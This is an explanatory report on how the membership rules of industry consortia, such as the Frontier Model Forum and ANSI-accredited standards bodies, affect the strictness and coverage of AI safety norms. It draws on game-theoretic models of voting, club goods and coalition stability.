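# How the Membership of Industry Consortia Shapes AI Safety Norms

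## What consortia are and how they choose their members

An industry consortium is a body that organisations, mostly firms, set up and run to write shared norms or specifications. It makes its own rules on who may join. Consortia have written many of the technical standards behind computing since the late 1980s. AI companies now use them to write safety norms, meaning shared expectations about reducing harm from AI, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, how much risk is too much, and which incidents a developer should report. The best-known example is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). These firms are competitors, and a norm they agree on may affect developers, customers and bystanders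 who had no part in writing it.

### Consortia, formal standards bodies and pledges

Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), do similar work under tighter rules. They must keep participation open, balance the interests on their committees and seek consensus. Researchers often group consortia and formal bodies together as standard-setting organisations (SSOs). Updegrove (2006), a lawyer who helps to set up consortia, observes in *Standards Stakeholders* that formal bodies include everyone's right to take part in their definition of "open". Consortia know that their standards affect consumers, but rarely feel obliged to include them.

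The worry about balance is more than a century old. Yates and Murphy, in *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, trace it to the International Association for Testing Materials, whose policy in the 1890s was to divide its committees almost equally between producers and consumers. The chairman of an American subcommittee on iron and steel added many steel makers, arguing that they would have to carry out the specifications and that they actually came to the meetings. Critics called the result a "Manufacturers' Specification" and "too lenient". After the American section broke away in 1902, it ruled that producers could never outnumber consumers and independent experts combined. The chairman had a point, since the firms that must carry out a norm have the most reason to attend, but they also have the most reason to want it lenient.

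The founders of consortia found the formal standards process slow and instead looked for a few firms that wanted the same thing. Five European computer makers, for example, set up the X/OPEN consortium in 1984. In *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) quote two standards practitioners who thought a consortium could work only if it was small and its members had similar preferences: "Almost by definition, these must be exclusive groups".

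The two types are not fully separate, because a norm that six companies wrote can become the first draft of an international one. ISO and IEC can publish a consortium's text as a "Publicly Available Specification", which requires much less procedure than a full international standard. Yates and Murphy point out that when such a text later enters the formal process on a fast track, the consortium has already set the agenda.

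In a government-brokered pledge, a government convenes companies and agrees a text with them. Unlike the members of a consortium, the signatories need no organisation, votes or procedure for admitting the next company. The standard example is the White House commitments on AI, which seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. Consortia can later fill in the details of such pledges. The FMF, for example, has published technical reports on how to implement the safety frameworks that companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

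### The levers of membership

Founders first shape a consortium by choosing whom to invite. These initial members usually write the charter, so later applicants join on terms that others have set.

Consortia also charge dues, which vary by membership tier. Updegrove put top-tier dues at typically $10,000 to $50,000 a year in 2006, and at up to $1 million in the most ambitious efforts. Top-tier members get a seat on the board, or a place in the small group of members that shares out the seats, and the board decides which standards the consortium will work on. A firm in a cheaper tier may have a full say in a committee's work but no say in whether the committee exists. Some consortia reduce this imbalance by reserving board seats for users or small companies. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains web standards, charges non-profits and very small firms much less.

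It is harder to tell from a rulebook how much weight each member has in decisions. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the main body for internet standards, has no members and takes no real votes; the chair of a working group judges when it has reached "rough consensus", sometimes by asking people to hum for their preferred option. When Yates and Murphy wrote, four of W3C's roughly 400 members were browser makers. Other members still considered them the most powerful, because a web standard is irrelevant if browsers do not implement it. The companies that train the most capable AI models have similar power over any norm about such models, whatever their share of the votes.

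Observer status lets an organisation follow the work, and perhaps comment, without a vote. It gives a consortium outside expertise at little risk to the majority. Consortia can also expel members, though expulsion serves mostly as a threat and requires a rule defining what a member must keep doing. Many consortia put more effort into their entry criteria than into such rules.

### A closed rule: the Frontier Model Forum

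The FMF publishes its criteria. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, as it stood in June 2025, lists three:

- **Capability.** A firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models, or deploy them at scale.
- **Safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating those risks. It must have review processes that can delay or suspend a model's deployment. It must also support safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
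- **Contribution.** It must take part in the Forum's activities and fund its safety work for at least three years.

The page sets no terms for removing a member that stops meeting them.

Eligibility for the Forum depends largely on how it defines "frontier". When the Forum began, Google's *Frontier Model Forum* defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that admits only developers in the lead. The later definition, in Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer some months behind the leaders can meet that definition, and the Forum says it chose the wording to bring in more participants. The threshold still rises as the technology improves, and a hospital that uses the models, a university that studies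 them or a consumer group cannot qualify. Representatives of the member firms make up the board that oversees the Forum, so incumbents presumably decide whether an applicant's evidence is good enough.

The safety criterion also complicates research on the effects of membership. A firm must have published guidelines and set up reviews before it can join, so if members later behave more carefully than non-members, some of that gap existed before they joined. This selection effect affects nearly every comparison between members and non-members.

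### A rule against dominance: the American balance requirement

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that develop American National Standards. Its requirements differ from the Forum's in almost every respect. ANSI (2025) opens participation to every party with a direct and material interest and forbids "undue financial barriers". Accredited organisations may not require voters to belong to any organisation or unreasonably restrict voting based on technical qualifications.

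The balance rule sorts a committee's voters into interest categories, considering at least producers, users and general interest. For most standards, no category should make up a majority of the voters, and for safety-related standards, none should exceed one-third.

The one-third limit for safety standards takes away a single industry's veto, at least when nobody abstains and approval requires two-thirds of those voting, which ANSI gives as an example of consensus. On a committee of 30 where everyone votes, a standard then needs 20 votes. Under the ordinary limit, producers may hold 15 seats, enough to block any standard by themselves. Under the safety limit they may hold 10, and the other 20 members can pass a standard even if all 10 object. To pass a standard of their own, producers need five votes from other categories under the ordinary limit and ten under the safety limit.

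ANSI's balance rule is less strict than it was in the 1970s, when ANSI's boards checked a committee's list of members against the limits before approving it. Baron and colleagues show that a new edition in 1983 turned the limits into "historical criteria", a phrase the current text keeps. A developer whose committee lacks balance must seek out the missing interests but need not find them, and ANSI may approve a different formula for balance. A separate clause prohibits dominance by any category, firm or person, but it requires a test for dominance only if an interested party complains in writing.

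There are also long-standing doubts about whether quotas work. In 1983, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer agency, noted that such limits seldom applied to the working groups that draft standards, and that sorting people into categories is often imperfect. In its 2019 guidance, ISO tells its national members not to use quotas, though it still asks them to seek balance. A fair procedure also doesn't guarantee a good standard. LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, which describes how US laser-safety standards are made, notes that ANSI approves the process behind a standard and not its content.

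### Why safety norms differ from compatibility standards

Baron and colleagues divide standards into three classes. Measurement standards specify how to measure something, performance standards set a minimum that a product or person must meet, and compatibility standards let products from different makers work together. AI safety norms fall mostly into the first two. A shared method for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is a kind of measurement standard. A threshold above which a developer must withhold the model is a performance standard. Consortia can also agree on security practices, reporting duties and public commitments. The Frontier Model Forum publishes issue briefs, technical reports and public comments, and has workstreams on biology, cyber security, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems and companies' safety frameworks. It also runs a fund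 for independent research and a voluntary arrangement for sharing information between firms, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes.

Most research on standard-setting concerns compatibility standards, where the incentives differ from those for safety norms. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, describe compatibility as a coordination game, in which each adopter gains when others adopt. Where one party's conduct spills over onto others, as with pollution, they describe a prisoners' dilemma, in which all would do better if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating.

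Suppose five developers are considering a safeguard. Each developer that adopts it loses 3 but gives all five, itself included, a benefit of 1, for example by making an accident that would discredit them all less likely. If all five adopt it, each gains 5 and loses 3, ending with 2. A developer that drops out still gains 4 from the others' efforts and loses nothing. Dropping out is better whatever the others do, but if all five drop out, each ends with 0. Now suppose the numbers are the same but only adopters benefit, as with a data format. Five adopters again end with 2 each, but one that drops out gets 0, so nobody wants to leave. Adoption is hard to start, though, because a lone adopter loses 3 and gains only 1.

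Writers on AI have long described safety as a collective action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race to the bottom on safety in these terms, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) expects developers to spend too little on safety because each prefers that others bear the cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, so a binding rule might raise firms' profits as well as public welfare. Members of a consortium therefore have a selfish reason to care what outsiders do, though they are still tempted to let others pay for safety.

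Some norms belong to both classes. A common format for incident reports, for example, becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, but filing the reports is a burden on each company. For norms that are mainly a burden, only part of the older research applies. Findings on who gets their way in a committee, or how long agreement takes, plausibly apply to safety norms too, but findings on adoption are much less likely to. Members of a compatibility consortium need others to take up their standard, and Updegrove considers that need the main check on their self-interest. The check is weaker for a safety consortium, whose members can write a norm that they already meet and lose few sales if nobody else follows it.

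### The questions and the main AI bodies

A consortium's membership may affect which norms it adopts. Norms vary in strictness, meaning how much they demand, and in coverage, the share of relevant developers that follow them. Admitting more firms might raise coverage and lower strictness, or it might do neither. Rival consortia might also lead developers to follow different rules on the same risk.

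The last question is when outsiders comply with a consortium's norm, fork it (copy and alter it), or write a rival norm. Outsiders are developers and other affected parties that the consortium turns away or never invites, or that decline to join. Dissatisfied members have similar options. Some browser makers felt that other companies were overriding them at W3C, and a separate group, WHATWG, formed to represent browser makers more directly. The editor of a WHATWG specification, typically from a browser company, decides what goes in it.

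AI bodies already differ widely in whom they admit. The FMF still had six members in late 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which works on open standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), reported 305 members within a year of its launch, including a bank and a philanthropy. The two games would predict this difference, since a body that writes compatibility standards gains from every recruit, but two cases are weak evidence. The table also lists a standards body still at the planning stage and the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA announced in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Virtualization Review's *NVIDIA Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reported the alliance's move to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects.

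| Body | Founded | Who may join | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (FMF) | July 2023 | Firms able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, with a documented safety record and a three-year funding commitment | Issue briefs, technical reports, information sharing, research grants |
| Agentic AI Foundation | December 2025 | Organisations of many kinds, in tiers that include Gold, Silver and Associate | Open standards for AI agents |
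| Open Secure AI Alliance (OSAA) | July 2026 | Early members include cloud, security and enterprise software companies; the Linux Foundation now hosts it | Open security tools, repair and disclosure of vulnerabilities |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA, tentative name) | Planned in 2026 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the planners | Standards for frontier AI (intended) |

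## Models of how the membership list changes what is agreed

In a formal model, a researcher can add one member to a consortium and hold everything else fixed, which is impossible in a real one. Models can therefore show how membership might change a norm, but not how often it does. Most of the relevant models concern technical standards, treaties or environmental programmes, and some of their assumptions do not hold for AI safety.

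### Five developers and one testing rule

Suppose five AI developers are discussing a shared rule on how long to test a model before release. They prefer 60, 45, 30, 10 and 0 days. Without a rule, competition drives all of them to zero. Assume that each developer dislikes a rule that is too long as much as one that is too short by the same number of days. Each will then accept any rule up to twice its preferred length. The 30-day developer, for example, will accept up to 60 days, because it finds 60 days no worse than none.

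If the rule needs everyone's consent, the most reluctant member sets the limit. The 60-, 45- and 30-day developers can agree on at most 60 days. The limit falls to 20 days when the 10-day developer joins, and to zero when the 0-day developer joins. The rule covers more developers each time, but total testing falls from 180 developer-days to 80 and then to zero.

Under majority voting, the predicted rule is the one the median member prefers. As many members want a longer testing period as want a shorter one, so no alternative can win a majority against that member's choice. The rule is 45 days for the first three developers and 30 days for all five. The larger group's rule is still less strict, but total testing rises from 135 to 150 developer-days.

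| Members (preferred days) | Strictest unanimous rule | Total testing | Majority rule | Total testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 45, 30 | 60 days | 180 | 45 days | 135 |
| 60, 45, 30, 10 | 20 days | 80 | 30 to 45 days | 120 to 180 |
| 60, 45, 30, 10, 0 | 0 days | 0 | 30 days | 150 |

The trade-off between strictness and coverage thus depends on the voting rule. If adoption requires two-thirds of the votes, four of the five members must agree, and the strictest rule that four of them prefer to no rule is 20 days. The total is then 100 developer-days, which is between the totals for unanimity and simple majority.

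The gain under majority voting also depends on the losers staying. Thirty days exceeds the limits of the 10-day and 0-day developers, so both would rather have no rule. If they leave and the other three vote again, the consortium returns to 45 days and 135 developer-days. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, raises the same objection to voting models of treaties, because a state that loses a vote can refuse to sign, while a legislative district must obey the law even if it loses. Broad membership under majority voting therefore helps only where something deters members from leaving, such as customers who insist on membership or a regulator that would otherwise step in.

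Developer-days are also a crude measure of safety. If most of the danger comes from the least careful developer, a rule helps only if the 0-day developer has to follow it. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable model, a strict rule for a few developers may do more good, as long as they include the developer of that model.

### Who joins, and who holds control

The example takes the list of members as given. Real firms decide whether to join, partly based on who controls the organisation. Fiedler, Larrain and Prüfer (2023) model both membership and control in *Membership, governance, and lobbying in standard-setting organizations*.

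One model divides firms into innovators, which own patented technologies, and implementers, which build the standard into products. Innovators first decide whether to join the consortium. Those that join then decide whether to become active, which means paying for the lobbying and committee work that gets a technology into the standard. Finally, the active innovators set a joint royalty, and implementers decide whether to adopt the standard at that price.

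An innovator can gain from membership through licensing or learning. Active members share the royalties equally. Every member, active or not, also learns from the technologies that others present, and firms that know little learn the most. Implementers join to sell products that use the standard.

In the model by Fiedler and colleagues, who joins depends on the cost of being active. When it is very low, every innovator joins. As it rises, middling innovators leave first, because they have little chance of getting a technology into the standard and less to learn than the weakest firms. The strongest firms stay to earn royalties, while the weakest stay to learn from the others. At higher costs only the very strongest remain, and if the cost is high enough, nobody joins. The result fits at least one large telecommunications body, where a few firms do most of the work and many small ones mainly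 attend. Fiedler and colleagues also suggest that a more varied membership raises the cost of winning support, which would connect their model to Simcoe's data on delays in internet standards committees.

In the model used to study control, a standard fails unless a certain share of implementers adopt it. A higher required share gives implementers more power, because the royalty must be low enough for the weakest of the required firms to break even.

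A small example with invented numbers shows why this can help or hurt. An innovator offers a standard worth 10 per unit of an implementer's strength, which might be its market share. Three implementers have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. Each pays a fixed 6 to adopt the standard, plus a royalty per unit of strength. An implementer that adopts therefore earns its strength times the difference between 10 and the royalty, minus 6.

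- **Two adopters required.** The innovator charges 7, the most that the implementer of strength 2 can bear, and collects 35. The implementers together earn 3, so the total is 38.
- **All three required.** The royalty must fall to 4. The innovator collects only 24, but the implementers earn 18. The total rises to 42, because one more firm now uses the standard at a gain.

The standard's survival depends on the innovator's costs. If taking part costs 20, the innovator stays and the broader requirement has helped. If taking part costs 30, the innovator leaves and everyone ends with nothing. With many innovators, the weaker ones drop out first, so the quality of the standard falls before it collapses. In a numerical example by Fiedler and colleagues, with ten innovators and twenty implementers, the requirement has no effect below 65%. Above that, implementers' profits rise until the requirement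 reaches 85%, where royalties no longer cover the innovators' costs and the standard collapses.

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that welfare first rises and then falls as implementers gain control. The middle of the curve is uncertain because, in their analysis, losing some innovators can raise or lower welfare. They infer welfare from the industry's profits, assuming that consumers gain when firms do. Qualcomm, a large patent licensor, funded the research. Fiedler and colleagues state that the funding did not affect the results.

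The model is also a reason to be wary when large firms call for inclusion. The strongest implementers gain most from a rule that brings in weak implementers, because it lowers royalties for everybody and the strongest pay the most. They gain even if the standard gets worse. The strongest innovators may favour the same rule because lower royalties discourage weaker innovators from taking part.

Much of this does not apply to AI safety. Developers rarely earn royalties on a test for dangerous abilities, so the licensing motive largely disappears. Learning is still a motive, but a weak one for a leading developer. The model also separates the firms that supply a standard from those that apply it, while a frontier developer does both. In the model, firms that stay out get nothing, but an AI developer outside a consortium benefits from its rivals' caution without taking the same precautions. Industry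 profits also cannot be used to measure welfare when an accident may harm people who never bought the product.

The trade-off behind the curve may still apply to AI safety norms. Developers hold much of the knowledge needed to write them. If users and independent experts had more votes, they would presumably ask for stricter norms, and at some point developers might send fewer engineers or leave. The best share of control for non-developers would then lie between none and all, but the model does not estimate it.

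### Starting with the committed

If reluctant members weaken a rule, a consortium could begin without them and admit them later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, made this argument about treaties. In their model, member states vote on a single policy that binds them all, and each reluctant founder shifts that policy towards less cooperation. They expect deeper cooperation in organisations that start small and then expand than in those that start large.

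The example of the five developers shows when the order of joining matters. Three founders voting by simple majority adopt 45 days. Suppose the two reluctant developers later come to prefer 25 days. Each would then accept 45 days over no rule, since its limit is 50. If all five had founded the consortium with these preferences, they would have adopted the median, 30 days. If the newcomers can reopen the rule by simple majority, it will also fall to 30 days, so the order of joining makes no difference.

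If changing an existing rule instead takes two-thirds of the votes, a shorter rule needs four votes and has only three, so 45 days stands. Total testing is then 225 developer-days instead of 150. Starting small therefore increases testing here only if the reluctant developers move some of the way by themselves and the founders' rule is hard to change. Until those developers join, three developers at 45 days do 15 fewer developer-days of testing per round of releases than five at 30, if all five would have stayed.

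The Frontier Model Forum's entry criteria resemble this approach, because an applicant has to bring its safety practices closer to the members' before it joins. The criteria do not show whether the Forum's norms became stricter as a result.

Research on trade gives the sequence some support. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups cooperate less deeply in their first agreement because their members want different things. They expect no such trade-off between size and depth in follow-up agreements. In the model of *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a coalition that starts small can become large over time.

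### Gilligan's reply: let obligations differ

Gilligan argues that the trade-off between broad membership and strict terms comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. Suppose two states want a clean lake and a third doesn't much care. The first two would not make the treaty more attractive to the third by polluting more, so they can keep their own strict limits and offer the third a looser one.

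In Gilligan's model, each state has a preferred level for its own pollution and wants everyone else's to be zero. One state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. The proposer offers each invited state just enough to make it sign and comply. In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2.

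| Pollution by | No treaty | Treaty among four | Treaty among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| Each of the three other cleaner states | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| The most polluting state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

Adding the most polluting state broadens the treaty and also deepens the cuts it requires. When that state cuts its pollution, the three cleaner states other than the proposer gain more than they need to sign, so the proposer can ask them to cut further. The proposer, which is also one of the cleaner states, allows itself slightly more pollution, but the four together still emit less than they do without the fifth.

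The result depends on every invited state having to accept. The most polluting state would be better off outside a treaty among the other four, benefiting from their cuts without making any, but in the model its refusal would stop the treaty for that round. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties usually take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them. A consortium of AI developers can also usually go ahead without a firm that refuses.

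Gilligan's historical examples suggest that founders often sought broad membership. The 1947 trade agreement, GATT, began with 23 members, about 60% of the market economies of the time, and soon admitted India despite its protectionism. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals started with states that accounted for 82% of world consumption, and it did not require them all to reach the same level. European monetary union, by contrast, needed a single policy, and its founders debated letting a "hard core" go first. Gilligan chose these cases to illustrate his argument, so they cannot test it.

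In the five-developer example, giving members different obligations would remove much of the problem. Three members could keep their 60 days while the 10-day developer promised 20. Total testing would be 200 developer-days, compared with 80 under a common unanimous rule. The three strict members should not object on competitive grounds, because the 10-day developer would otherwise stay outside and test for zero days.

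Some AI safety norms can vary between companies. Testing times and risk thresholds can differ, and under the commitments made at the Seoul summit each company writes its own safety framework. But a shared method for measuring a dangerous ability has to be the same for everyone, or nobody can compare the results. Gilligan makes a similar exception for agreements whose purpose is to settle on a single policy.

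Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that a uniform treaty wastes incentives by offering every state the same deal regardless of its compliance costs, but that separate deals require much more negotiation. The extra negotiation may be tolerable for a consortium of six, but a body with hundreds of members would probably need a few standard categories.

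A norm can be demanding in more than one way. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the simple trade-off "probably misleading" because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific an agreement's obligations are. An AI consortium might keep a reluctant developer by shortening the testing period while still requiring an outside audit. The five-developer example cannot represent such a bargain because it describes the norm with a single number of days.

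### Membership as a reputation

Giving members different obligations creates a new difficulty if developers join partly for the reputation that membership gives them. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, apply the economic theory of clubs to voluntary environmental programmes. Customers, regulators and investors may want to reward careful firms but cannot easily identify them. A firm's own promises are not very credible, but a programme's label can provide better evidence that the firm is careful. The main burden of earning the label is meeting the programme's requirements.

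The label is what economists call a club good, because the programme can deny it to non-members and one member's use of it leaves no less for the others. Its value rises at first as more firms join and more people recognise it, but a label that every firm holds does little to identify the leaders. Stricter requirements should make the label more valuable, but fewer firms will find it worth the cost.

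Suppose buyers cannot tell members apart and judge a label by the average. Three developers that test for 60 days have a label worth 60 days. If they admit the 10-day developer after it promises to test for 20, the members' total testing rises from 180 to 200 developer-days, but the average falls to 50. The strict members lose part of the reputation they earned, so they may refuse a newcomer whose admission would improve safety. One solution is to award different labels for different levels of performance. The LEED programme for green buildings, for example, has four tiers, from Certified to Platinum.

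A label can keep its value despite a lenient entry rule, though. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, admits firms with poor records of obeying the law, but they must set up a management system. In the early 2000s this cost between $25,000 and over $100,000 per facility, including an outside audit. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining reduced the time a facility spent in breach of regulations. They controlled for past compliance and tried to correct for the selection effect, but had no direct evidence of why the programme worked.

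That result suggests that members' obligations after joining may matter more than their conduct before. If a programme lets members ignore its requirements, its reputation is likely to suffer. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions as protections against this. The Frontier Model Forum's published criteria are much more detailed on entry than on any of these.

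A programme can also lose credibility by changing its rules. Its sponsors may build a reputation on strict requirements and then quietly weaken them, and outsiders are especially likely to suspect an industry association of doing so. Firms, in contrast, worry that a programme will raise its demands after they have spent money on joining. Giving outsiders a role in rule-making or requiring a large majority for changes can reassure both groups. But a large-majority requirement also makes rules hard to tighten, which is a drawback for AI because a threshold that suited last year's models may be too weak for the next ones.

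Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in an earlier paper called *Green Clubs*, put the question of size into a formula. They write total welfare as

W = n[f(θ) − αθ − c(n)] + Nβg(nθ)

Here n is the number of members and θ is the strictness of the club's standard. A buyer gains f(θ) from a greener product, which costs αθ extra to make. Each member's share of the club's running costs is c(n). The last term is the public benefit, which all N consumers enjoy whether or not they buy from members, and β is its weight.

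The running cost per member, c(n), falls at first as more firms share the fixed costs, then rises as the club becomes harder to manage. If strictness is fixed and the aim is the highest net gain per member, the club should stop growing at the size where c(n) is lowest. The public benefit, however, depends on members times strictness, nθ, the same product as developer-days, and this is a reason to admit more firms.

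Who runs a club should affect its size. Van 't Veld and Kotchen assume that an industry sponsor serves the average member, a government serves everyone, and an environmental group cares mainly about the public benefit. Under these assumptions, an industry club will tend to be smaller than the public would want when the public benefit is large. Competition law determines whether the club may turn away a qualified firm.

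Government-sponsored clubs can also be small. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash studied how US Environmental Protection Agency programmes balance attracting members against upholding standards. According to the abstract, the programmes with the most significant regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, a puzzle it attributes to how the agencies designed them.

In some industries, firms want every competitor to join, because an accident at one company damages the reputation of all. A leading AI developer may likewise want its least careful rival in a common programme before that rival causes a scandal, but it may also want an exclusive label to win customers.

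Club theory assumes that an audience notices the label and rewards it, which is doubtful for AI safety. A customer who pays for a capable model may not pay more for one that is less likely to harm strangers. The largest developers are also famous enough for people to judge them individually. Potoski and Prakash note that a label is worth more to firms that have no other way to show their quality, such as exporters in countries with weak regulation. By the same logic, a little-known developer would gain more from joining an AI safety consortium than the firms that founded it. Those firms compete for many of the same customers, so a label they share may give them little advantage.

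### Cheating, learning and competition

These models need some way to enforce members' commitments. Van 't Veld and Kotchen first assume that a club monitors its members perfectly, then relax that assumption. In Gilligan's model, members punish a cheat by temporarily returning to their old pollution levels. The equivalent in AI would be for developers to skip their own tests after one member skipped its tests, which would increase the danger that the norm is meant to reduce. They would also have to detect the cheating, and a company's internal testing is hard to observe from outside.

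Another common assumption is that membership does not change what a firm wants. Potoski and Prakash describe a sociological alternative, in which firms learn good practice from one another and come to share standards of appropriate behaviour. If that happens in AI, a year inside a consortium might lead the 10-day developer to prefer 30 days. Keeping it out until it is more committed would then remove one influence that could make it more committed.

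Competition from developers outside the agreement may matter most. In the five-developer example, each developer compares a rule with no rule and ignores rivals that the rule does not cover. Each state in Gilligan's model also has a preferred pollution level that does not depend on what other states do. But AI developers that test for 60 days may lose customers to rivals that release at once, so the longest testing period they would accept is probably shorter when more rivals stay outside. A reluctant developer would still shorten the required period by joining, but its membership would also let the others accept a longer one. If the second effect is larger, the rule becomes stricter as it covers more developers.

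## Models of when coalitions split and what outsiders do

Developers can usually stay out of a consortium or leave it if they dislike its norms. Economists call a coalition stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The definition comes from research on price-fixing, and economists later applied it to environmental treaties, where outsiders also benefit from members' efforts without contributing.

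### When a coalition is stable

In *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and produce less to raise the market price. The other firms sell as much as they like at the higher price, so they always earn more than the members. A member deciding whether to leave has to weigh the extra sales against the fall in price its departure would cause.

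Write M(k) for a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and O(k) for an outsider's. The cartel is stable if

O(k − 1) ≤ M(k) and M(k + 1) ≤ O(k)

The first condition means that no member gains by leaving, and the second means that no outsider gains by joining. With a finite number of identical firms, some cartel always meets both. The proof adds firms to the cartel one at a time. If an outsider gains by joining, the larger cartel meets the first condition, because a firm that left would lose that gain. This stops when no outsider gains by joining or no outsiders remain.

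In a numerical example by d'Aspremont and colleagues, the only stable cartel in an industry of four or more firms has three members. With ten firms, their formulas give each member a profit of 0.1279, compared with 0.1275 if it left. An outsider earns 0.1308 and would earn 0.1302 if it joined. Members gain so little by staying that a small membership fee would break up the cartel.

The economist Scott Barrett applied the same idea to treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he asked which agreements could last when no third party can enforce them. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) presents a simpler model, in which the signatories decide together whether to cooperate and each non-signatory decides alone.

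Suppose ten identical AI developers can each adopt a safety measure. Each adoption takes 2.5 units of payoff from the adopter and gives all ten developers 1 unit each. A developer that adopts the measure alone loses 1.5, so none does. Two developers adopting it together would each lose 0.5, but three would each gain 0.5.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
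|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 if they adopt, so they don't | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 9 |

A coalition of three is stable because if one member leaves, the other two drop the measure and everyone gets nothing. No fourth developer joins, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 1.5. The ten developers together gain 22.5, compared with 75 if all of them adopted the measure.

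In this model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. That ratio is 2.5 here, so three developers join. A less valuable measure therefore attracts a larger coalition. If each adoption gave every developer only 0.3, the coalition would need nine members to break even, and nine would join. They would achieve 90% of the possible gain, but the possible gain would be only 5 instead of 75. Barrett called this the paradox of cooperation. Most earlier work on it relied on simulations, but *Barrett's paradox of cooperation* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2024) derived it in full. The paradox depends on the payoffs, however, and some later models produce large coalitions even when there is much to gain.

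Members might try to keep everyone in by threatening to abandon the measure if anybody left, but Barrett argues that members who can talk to each other would not carry out the threat. If one of ten developers left, the other nine would get 6.5 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. Barrett's argument is a problem for Gilligan's model, in which one state's refusal stops the whole treaty. Even when the game is repeated, Barrett's model with these numbers allows at most three developers to sustain full cooperation.

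The limit of three applies even though the model assumes that signatories always keep their promises. Firms can make more enforceable commitments than states can, because a court can enforce a lawful contract between them. Such a contract could stop a member from cheating, but it cannot bind a developer that never signed it.

### What makes an outsider comply

Once the coalition has three members, an outsider that adopts the measure pays 2.5 and gets 1 back. It complies if staying out costs it at least the remaining 1.5. Customers might buy only from developers that follow the norm, an insurer might charge the others more, or a government might keep them out of its market. In general, an outsider complies when

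loss from staying out + its own benefit from adopting ≥ its cost of adopting

At exactly 1.5, the outsider is indifferent. If customers and insurers care only about its conduct, it need not join, and staying out saves the dues but leaves it with no say in the norm.

An outsider's loss probably depends on how many developers have already joined. An insurer is unlikely to penalise seven developers for ignoring a norm that three follow. Suppose an outsider loses 0.3 for each member. With three members it loses 0.9, so it stays out. With five it loses 1.5 and is indifferent, and with six it is better off joining. Coalitions of three and of all ten are now both stable. A coalition of four or five shrinks to three, while one of seven grows to ten.

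The developers could get past this threshold by agreeing that the norm takes effect only when six have signed. A developer that signs then doesn't have to follow the norm until enough others have signed. Barrett's *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997) found that a credible threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has such a minimum participation clause. If the threat works, nobody has to restrict trade. *Impact of social externalities on the formation of an international environmental agreement* instead models additional benefits for members, and finds that any coalition that no member wants to leave expands to include every country.

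The main historical example is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Barrett credits its trade sanctions with deterring countries from staying out. But its task was unusually easy, because the benefits of a ban were so large that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. Barrett later warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

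The same doubt applies to a consortium that threatens outsiders itself. In the example, each new adopter is worth 1 to every existing member. If a member loses more than that by refusing to do business with an outsider, the outsider has reason to think the member will give in. A threat from an insurer or a government buyer is more believable if that party has its own reasons to avoid careless developers.

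### When an outsider forks the norm or writes its own

Outsiders under pressure do not always comply, because some can satisfy their customers with a different norm. A developer with a large home market may need only its own government's approval. Complying may also be much more expensive for a developer that works differently from the consortium's members, who tend to write norms around methods they already use. For example, a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a model after release is easy to follow for a company that runs the model on its own servers and nearly impossible for one that lets anyone download it.

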